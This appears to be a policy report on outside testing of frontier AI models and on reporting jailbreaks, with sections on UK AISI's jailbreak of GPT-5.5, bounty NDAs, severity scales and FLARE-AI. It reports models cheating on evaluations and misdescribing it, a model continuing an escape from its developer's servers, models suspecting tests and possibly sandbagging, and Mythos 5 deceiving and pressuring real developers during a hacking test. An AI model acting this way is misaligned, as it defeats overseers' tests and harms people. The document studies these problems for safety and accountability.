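OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with open weights, so it could not recall the model afterward. To see in advance what an attacker could do with a copy, OpenAI trained versions of the model to comply with dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking. It then tested whether these versions reached the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

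OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. METR says OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

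According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR, which made 17 of the 22, reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The counts may differ because METR considered one of its six urgent requests only partly met.

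Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can fix errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could decide whether a model counted as dangerous. After the reviews, OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures to better prepare its simulated attacker. It also built a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that were not online, so no model could have memorised them. Twelve PhD scientists set the human standard. Every model scored below the threshold of 36.4%, the level of an 80th-percentile expert.

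OpenAI also declined three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. Another was to give the model several tries at every test and keep the best answer, but OpenAI expected little gain from full reruns.

OpenAI only partly met one of METR's requests, which was for clear criteria for what makes a model "High". OpenAI first told METR that it decided through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help make the tests harder, but it could not check how close the model had come to being rated "High".

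SecureBio also tested a maliciously retrained version of gpt-oss. The retrained model generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weights model at the time, although OpenAI had not retrained DeepSeek's model in the same way. This result alone would have suggested that releasing gpt-oss would give the public new abilities. But Chinese developers then published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that its model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

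The reviewers influenced the evidence behind the release by prompting OpenAI to run tests it probably would not have run otherwise. There is no sign that they changed the decision. The harder tests had the same result, and OpenAI released the model.

### UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had several safeguards against misuse for hacking. The model itself refused clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower model checked those and blocked dangerous answers. OpenAI could also restrict or ban accounts that were repeatedly flagged, while vetted security professionals could apply for looser limits.

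UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI, it produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query the company had supplied for the test, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured.

OpenAI released the model anyway, with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (OpenAI, 2026). Separate groups of external testers had also attacked the hacking safeguards. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that those groups found and OpenAI verified, but this claim does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak.

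Of the three cases, UK AISI's jailbreak is the clearest example of influence. OpenAI changed its safeguards after UK AISI found a specific vulnerability, and it credits UK AISI with the finding. It is uncertain whether the changes fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI could have found out by waiting for UK AISI to test a correctly configured version, perhaps with only a short delay, but it was not required to wait.

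Outside advice on GPT-5.5 supported keeping some uses open as well as tightening safeguards. OpenAI asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of advisers, where the safeguards might obstruct legitimate defenders. The council recommended leaving many kinds of authorised vulnerability research open to everyone and reserving more sensitive work for vetted users.

### Testing one version and releasing another

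Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers often examine something slightly different from what the public gets. Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4, and UK AISI tested a version of GPT-5.5 whose safeguards did not match the final ones. Apollo also tested what OpenAI called a "representative checkpoint" of the final GPT-5.5 model, though readers have to trust OpenAI that it was representative.

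Testing early does have the advantage of leaving time to retrain. Late in Opus 4's training, Anthropic discovered that the model would generally continue an escape from the company's servers once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic added training against this only near the end, and the behaviour largely remained in the released model. The company judged that its security was good enough to prevent a real escape. A sensible schedule would include an early test, to find problems while the developer can still fix them, and a second test on the release version.

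The public can only spot a mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model if the developer says which version the testers saw. Fortune reported in May 2025 that Google and OpenAI had both drawn criticism because the model cards (safety reports) for their latest models were late or missing. Without a model card at launch, the public cannot tell whether outsiders tested the released version, an earlier one, or none.

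### Models that cheat

Even a test of the right version can mislead if the model cheats. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, while others probed the evaluation software or attacked systems unrelated to the task. When asked, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, so UK AISI suspects that cheating depends more on how developers train models than on capability.

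Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, sometimes by a great deal. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the model was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the upper end of that range. The two estimates give a company little clear guidance on whether to release the model, but the gap between them is a useful warning about it.

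### Models that suspect a test

Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate, because they may behave better than they would in real use or hide what they can do. In 2025, Anthropic found few signs that Opus 4 recognised tests. An automated check flagged possible remarks about being tested in 5 of 414 test conversations. Apollo has since measured a rise across OpenAI's models in clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. These signs appeared in 11.7% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5.

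By late 2026 the figures were much higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic examined the same model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found these signs in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

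That leaves open how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of either. The complaint is fair, because a model that behaves well in 43% of conversations because it has noticed the test is much more worrying than one that would have behaved well regardless. The percentage alone cannot show which of the two a model is.

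Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by giving the model a reason to score below 50%. The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of those samples it showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test, and sometimes named the kind of test. It showed no such signs in the comparison samples, where it had no reason to score badly. Apollo could not tell whether the model was unwilling to sandbag or did well because it had noticed it was being tested.

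Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has tried to make its scenarios more realistic by basing them on real internal work, but it admits that its methods for measuring models' suspicion that they are being tested are imperfect.

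Reading a model's chain of thought has been one of the best ways to find out what it suspects, but may be becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked several properties that help overseers catch a model misbehaving. Many of them were weakening in UK AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Why developers limit access

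Developers have real reasons to restrict outside testers, and Charnock and colleagues describe most of them. A tester who can study the safety classifiers learns how to defeat them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Probabilities from a model's output can reveal its size and design to competitors. Testers who work for several companies might accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Preparing access safely also takes staff time, often when the company is trying to launch.

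An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 strengthened the security argument. The institute was testing seven models on simulated corporate networks and had given them internet access, as a real attacker would have. It had the developers' classifiers switched off for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to see what the models could do without them. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took unauthorized actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for targets, created fake identities and pressed them to accept malicious code. The developers refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

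UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. On October 1, 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its work.

The incident is good evidence that outside testers need strong security, but much weaker evidence that tests should stay inside the companies, because that same month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models. Helpful-only models are dangerous in any laboratory with poor controls.

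The arguments from secrecy and speed are harder to assess, because only the developer knows how much a leak or a week's delay would hurt it. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may well outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often commission outside tests that no law requires. But this practice shows only that companies find the present, limited tests worthwhile, and they might not feel the same about a month of white-box access.

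### Proposals for wider access

Technical measures can resolve much of the conflict between access and security. A developer can let testers examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything testers do, and secure rooms for reading sensitive documents, all of which other industries already use. They also recommend that testers keep access to a model version after the company replaces it, so that others can repeat the results. A single contact person at the company would save staff time.

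Information can help testers as much as deeper access to the model. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test conditions might be misleading. METR writes in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements. Using AI to review the reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. However, when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, it mostly left out the question of whether the model might sabotage OpenAI's own work, because answering it convincingly might require far closer cooperation with the developer.

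After the gpt-oss review, METR asked OpenAI to open its risk thresholds to outside scrutiny. Ideally, a developer would publish its thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Where new tests make that impractical, METR suggests that the developer could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This would be much easier than providing white-box access, and it would let reviewers see whether the developer had changed its thresholds after learning the results.

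Developers can also spread testing over a gradual launch, though this doesn't help with open-weight models. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept testing the safeguards while only a limited group had access to the model. It said it would reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again, and it had already used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A limited preview gives outsiders more time and lets them test the version people are using, but by then the company has already decided to begin the release.

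Governments have so far asked for less than these proposals. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A developer could therefore keep its promise while giving testers three days with an early version. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

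## Reporting safeguard flaws after release

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can try to get past its safeguards, including people the developer would never have invited to test it. Someone who jailbreaks Claude Fable 5 into writing an attack tool can now report this to Anthropic and later publish the method. But a person who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a chemical weapon can usually only sign an agreement not to discuss the finding without permission, or write to a company that may never answer.

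### The path of a report

In software security, coordinated disclosure has been routine for decades. A researcher who finds a bug works out how to reproduce it and reports it privately to the vendor, who judges how serious it is and writes a fix. The researcher publishes the finding after that, or when an embargo of a few months runs out, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If the bug affects several vendors, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate between them, as it has since 1988. It passes them the report, helps arrange the embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

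There are few agreed rules for any stage of handling a jailbreak, from finding and submitting it to grading, repair and publication. The finder first has to show that the jailbreak wasn't a fluke, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts attacks that hijack its AI agents only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The finder then needs somewhere to send the report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or which flaws each channel was for.

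After an outside researcher reports a jailbreak, the company alone decides how serious it is and when to fix it. The terms the researcher signed determine whether they may ever publish the finding.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a bug

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by changing particular lines of code, then check that the fault has gone, but a jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and Kumari's *Explained* describes how jailbreaks exploit the gap between the two. A user can keep rewording the same request, so blocking one version leaves many others.

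In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* concludes from this that jailbreaks are permanent and that companies should manage them as they manage software vulnerabilities. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they would do, so it doesn't justify leaving a known one unfixed.

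Repairs can also block harmless requests, a side effect that software patches rarely have. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous, which range from ransomware to professional penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses). They are meant to allow the most harmless, such as debugging, and they block a large share of the category in between as a safety margin. When Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found, the new classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. A developer that blocked every reported jailbreak this way might make its model very safe but block so many harmless requests that few programmers would want to use it.

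Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 repair partly supports them, since Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But that was one narrow technique, and Anthropic was under unusual pressure to fix it while Fable 5 was offline.

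Companies that host their own models can change a classifier on their servers and protect every user at once, whereas software vendors' customers may take months to install a patch. Companies cannot do this for models whose weights they have released openly.

### What each company accepts

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before launch. In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The main channels differ a good deal:

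| Channel | Who can use it | Jailbreaks it covers | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's private bounties | Accepted applicants | The same kinds of weapon | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Hacking with Fable 5 | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
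| OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | None | Does not apply |
| Google, Meta and xAI bounties | Varies | None | Does not apply |

Researchers apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and, if accepted, get an invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers that guard against weapons questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

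The cyber jailbreak programme, which Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because of outside pressure, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak. The timing supports this, as Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted the controls. If they are right, the open channel is another result of Amazon's report.

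There is also a plausible safety reason for the difference, since defenders can repair software once they learn of an attack but have no similar way to protect people from a nerve agent. That justifies keeping the model's dangerous answers and the exact prompts secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also do, but not stopping a researcher from describing a repaired jailbreak in general terms.

The largest change to a bounty since August has been for conventional software flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical vulnerability in its products, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). This gives skilled people a strong reason to look for ways into OpenAI's accounts and servers instead of ways past its models' safeguards.

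### Unanswered and disputed reports

xAI (now SpaceXAI) excludes model behaviour from its bug bounty and directs such reports to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

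Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting options. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also file a legal complaint, which Google warns may not lead to any action. Neither option lets a user explain how a jailbreak works, so Google might learn that one answer was bad without learning how to prevent similar ones.

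Having contacts inside a company helps somewhat. FAR.AI's staff know people at several developers, and Gleave finds that the companies listen. But the companies dispute how severe a flaw is, don't guarantee a fix, and set their own timetable for making one.

This evidence is first-hand, but it covers only a few cases and comes from two people who would benefit from better reporting channels. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak despite its silence, but the finder could not know whether it was safe to publish, and coordinated disclosure depends on knowing that.

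Companies may have a legal reason to stay quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. But an unanswered email is also a record, and a jury might judge a company more harshly for ignoring it than for fixing the flaw promptly. Fear of liability could explain xAI's silence, but so could having too few staff to answer reports.

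NDAs cause a different problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because it is unclear whether someone who has reported it to Anthropic under an NDA may then tell OpenAI. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when a jailbreak affects the most models. NDAs also discourage some people from taking part. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One said the work was in their field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

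Many researchers who reject these terms post their jailbreaks on social media. In June 2026 one researcher posted what they presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said the researcher had only coaxed the model to continue after it refused, and that the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic may well be right, but it was deciding what counted as a successful attack on its own product.

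### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon and other companies to rate jailbreaks that enable hacking. One purpose was to let companies and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms, which they had failed to do in June. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

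A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
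- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The scorer starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. The scorer may raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

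Anthropic rates jailbreaks by severity. For example, it rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks as CJS-4, while it rates help with a textbook attack from common tutorials as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Because of the discoverability axis, the finder's conduct affects the score. A difficult technique scores 0 on this axis if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is on social media. This makes sense as a measure of current danger. It also means that a company can truthfully rate a jailbreak lower because the finder behaved responsibly.

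Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the scorer would have gone on to the other three axes. Even if the total had come out low because the technique was narrow, the scorer could have raised the level because Log4Shell was a serious new flaw in widely deployed software. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

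### Scoring Amazon's report

Amazon's report is a good test of the scale, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The scores below are illustrative.

| What attackers are assumed to have already | Capability gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All widely available tools, including weaker AI models | 0 | CJS-0 |
| Conventional tools and AI models that anyone can download | 0 | CJS-0 |
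| Conventional tools only | Above 0 | Perhaps low or medium |

Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with similar public resources, which the company had said in June include weaker AI models. Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same proof of concept, so under the draft the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops.

Kimi K2.7, the Chinese open-weights model, did both tasks, so the answer is the same even without the models from American companies. Officials might object to counting those models, which make up most of the group, because the government could restrict them too.

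The result changes if the baseline contains no AI models. Conventional scanners would recognise the known vulnerabilities in Amazon's sample but might miss the ones the researchers had planted in new code, so a model that found those and wrote a proof of concept would give an attacker some help. The other axes would then matter. Breadth would be modest, because the bypass worked on several vulnerabilities but produced only one proof of concept. Ease of weaponization would be low, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would be fairly high, because the method was a simple rewording.

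The first baseline is the most defensible, because real attackers can use other AI models. But as ordinary models improve, the same dangerous answer counts for less, and each developer can cite the others' models to defend its own. If every company released a model that could write working exploits, a jailbreak that produced an exploit would rate CJS-0 at all of them. The scale measures only what one jailbreak adds, so a government can't use it to judge whether the industry as a whole has released models that are too dangerous.

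The choice of scorer also matters. Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in its minor category. Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, didn't think it described a bypass, so in her view there was nothing to score. Anthropic had chosen her, though she told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by Willison, that it was not paying her. She also thought nobody could fix the behaviour without harming defenders. Anthropic's draft treats the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level, so a more worried scorer could have cited the same difficulty to justify a higher level.

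Officials were worried about what Mythos could do without its safeguards, which none of the four axes measures directly. They could have argued that the score understated the danger and used the discretion to raise the score, if that discretion extends to jailbreaks with no capability gain. Under the scale, they would have had to make that argument openly, though this probably wouldn't have settled the dispute.

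Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. It drafted the scale just after a shutdown that it considered unjustified, and the jailbreak that led to the shutdown scores zero on that scale. However, Anthropic also built a new classifier to block the jailbreak, despite some downsides for its customers, so its response did not depend only on the score.

### Other scales

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released a very similar scale in November 2026. It has four axes scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain again matters most, and a zero means the company should still handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies. A 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as a model with no safeguards. This score comes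 closer to what worried officials about Mythos, but the scorer still needs evidence that the jailbreak released those abilities. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

0DIN, an AI bug bounty backed by Mozilla, scores jailbreaks quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

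V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. R is the share of forbidden subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and F is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers that average 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24), or 6.95 out of 10.

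0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain, and it gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on every company's model. Anthropic's scale may give the same jailbreak a score of zero because every model can produce the same answer. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding out how many products need fixing, and Anthropic's for deciding whether an attacker has gained anything.

Experience in software security suggests that relying on a single score is risky. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, on which Anthropic modelled its scale, rates how severe a flaw is in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by this score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. A jailbreak score is similarly incomplete, because the same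 technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that runs a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot.

Resilient Cyber also argues that the companies whose models are being assessed should not own the scale, and prefers a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards. The article's author discloses having helped found OWASP's own AI scoring project. The argument is still sound, because so much depends on what the owner allows into the baseline.

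### Legal risk and the safe harbor letter

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for direct channels for reporting flaws and a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. According to ReadWrite, they argued that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that auditors feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said the only thing that worked was a "gotcha" moment that embarrassed a company in public.

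Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that safe harbors for outside evaluators could increase transparency. Percy Liang and Deb Raji, who had signed the letter, both contributed to the report, so this advice came partly from people who already supported the proposal. The report set out principles and did not endorse any bill.

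Companies have done less. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that existing safe harbors might not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from the security programmes that offer this protection. Anthropic's cyber programme partly fills this gap by inviting jailbreak reports, but it covers only one subject and one model.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that a company often can't tell a researcher from a criminal during a test. Both may ask for the same harmful instructions, so a promise not to ban researchers could delay a ban on a criminal. Requiring researchers to register before testing, or to report flaws within a few days, would reduce this risk, though registration would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident.

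A company's promise of safe harbor also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed included any guidance on this. Safe harbors also don't require companies to read the reports they receive.

### FLARE-AI

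In 2025, Longpre and other researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for the people who file them, and a way to share reports among everyone affected. FLARE-AI, launched on July 1, 2026, is an attempt to build such a reporting system. It is a free online form where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system.

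The designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only 3 let people report anonymously, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. One OpenAI form had 7 fields and another organisation's had 53. Someone whose jailbreak worked on several models might have to fill in several forms, each with its own definition of a flaw.

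The designers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who file reports wanted a short form, while recipients wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product. As a compromise, FLARE-AI first asks a few classifying questions, then shows only the fields that apply. The form has 17 to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The person filing can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to several recipients at once.

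CERT/CC plans to connect FLARE-AI to its own disclosure process. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC could then give an AI flaw a public identification number and notify all affected companies and users, as it does for software flaws.

FLARE-AI can make reporting easier, but companies may still not respond. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that at launch it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Easier reporting may also bring in many weak reports, which somebody has to sort. Sending a working jailbreak to several recipients makes a leak more likely. NDAs could also stop participants in the private bounties from reporting their most serious findings through FLARE-AI.

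### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle the whole process of reporting jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo long enough for a fix, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

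Those figures might be the most valuable part. As long as NDAs cover bounty findings, outsiders can't tell whether reports lead to better safeguards or are ignored. A company that took three months to fix serious jailbreaks would find the delay harder to defend if published figures showed that its competitors took a week.

Existing and planned programs handle some reports of safeguard flaws. According to CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, 0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 for flaws in many companies' models and reviews every submission itself. But it also uses the findings in security products that it sells, so it has a commercial interest in them. The US government is setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under an executive order of June 2, 2026, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse covers cybersecurity, so it might not help someone reporting a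 jailbreak about biological weapons.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for the most capable models. Spies and criminals would badly want to steal these jailbreaks, so the clearinghouse would need strong security. It would also need specialists who could judge whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous. If AI companies funded the clearinghouse, it might be reluctant to give their models bad grades, though a fixed levy would carry less of this risk than voluntary payments.

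Notifying the government is the hardest part to get right. Officials need to know about a serious jailbreak, but since June 2026 companies have known that such a report can lead to a product's removal from the market within two days. A developer that expected this would have good reason to stay out of a voluntary clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's common grading standard would help only if the government also agreed how it would respond to each grade.

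The clearinghouse would also have less leverage over AI companies than CERT/CC has over software vendors. CERT/CC can publish details of a bug even if the vendor has done nothing, and users can then often protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature. If the clearinghouse published an unfixed jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, attackers could use it immediately and the public could do nothing to protect itself. The clearinghouse could still announce that a company had missed its deadline without describing the jailbreak. That would embarrass the company, but it might also prompt others to look for the flaw.

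## Published findings and public criticism

A researcher who finds a fault in a released model can publish the finding instead of reporting it privately, and doesn't need a contract with the company or contacts there to do so. Other people then repeat the test, journalists and users spread the results, and the company has to answer to its customers and sometimes to a regulator.

Published findings are most effective when anyone can reproduce the fault. A company can dismiss one screenshot as a fluke or a fake, but the fault is harder to dismiss once thousands of users get the same result. Findings also have more influence when people can judge the harm without an expert to explain it. Companies give way faster when the remedy is easy. Switching off a demo takes minutes, while retraining a model can take months.

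Publishing a way to misuse a model lets readers use it until the company fixes the problem. Public attention also goes to faults that are easy to show, such as ridiculous answers. Evidence that a model gives real help with a pathogen does not spread as quickly, because a responsible researcher would keep most of it secret. A company that responds only to public pressure may therefore fix embarrassing faults before dangerous ones.

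### Galactica

On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Anyone could use an online demo to request a literature review or an encyclopedia article. Scientists soon posted convincing-sounding nonsense that Galactica had written, including made-up papers credited to real researchers and an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on November 17.

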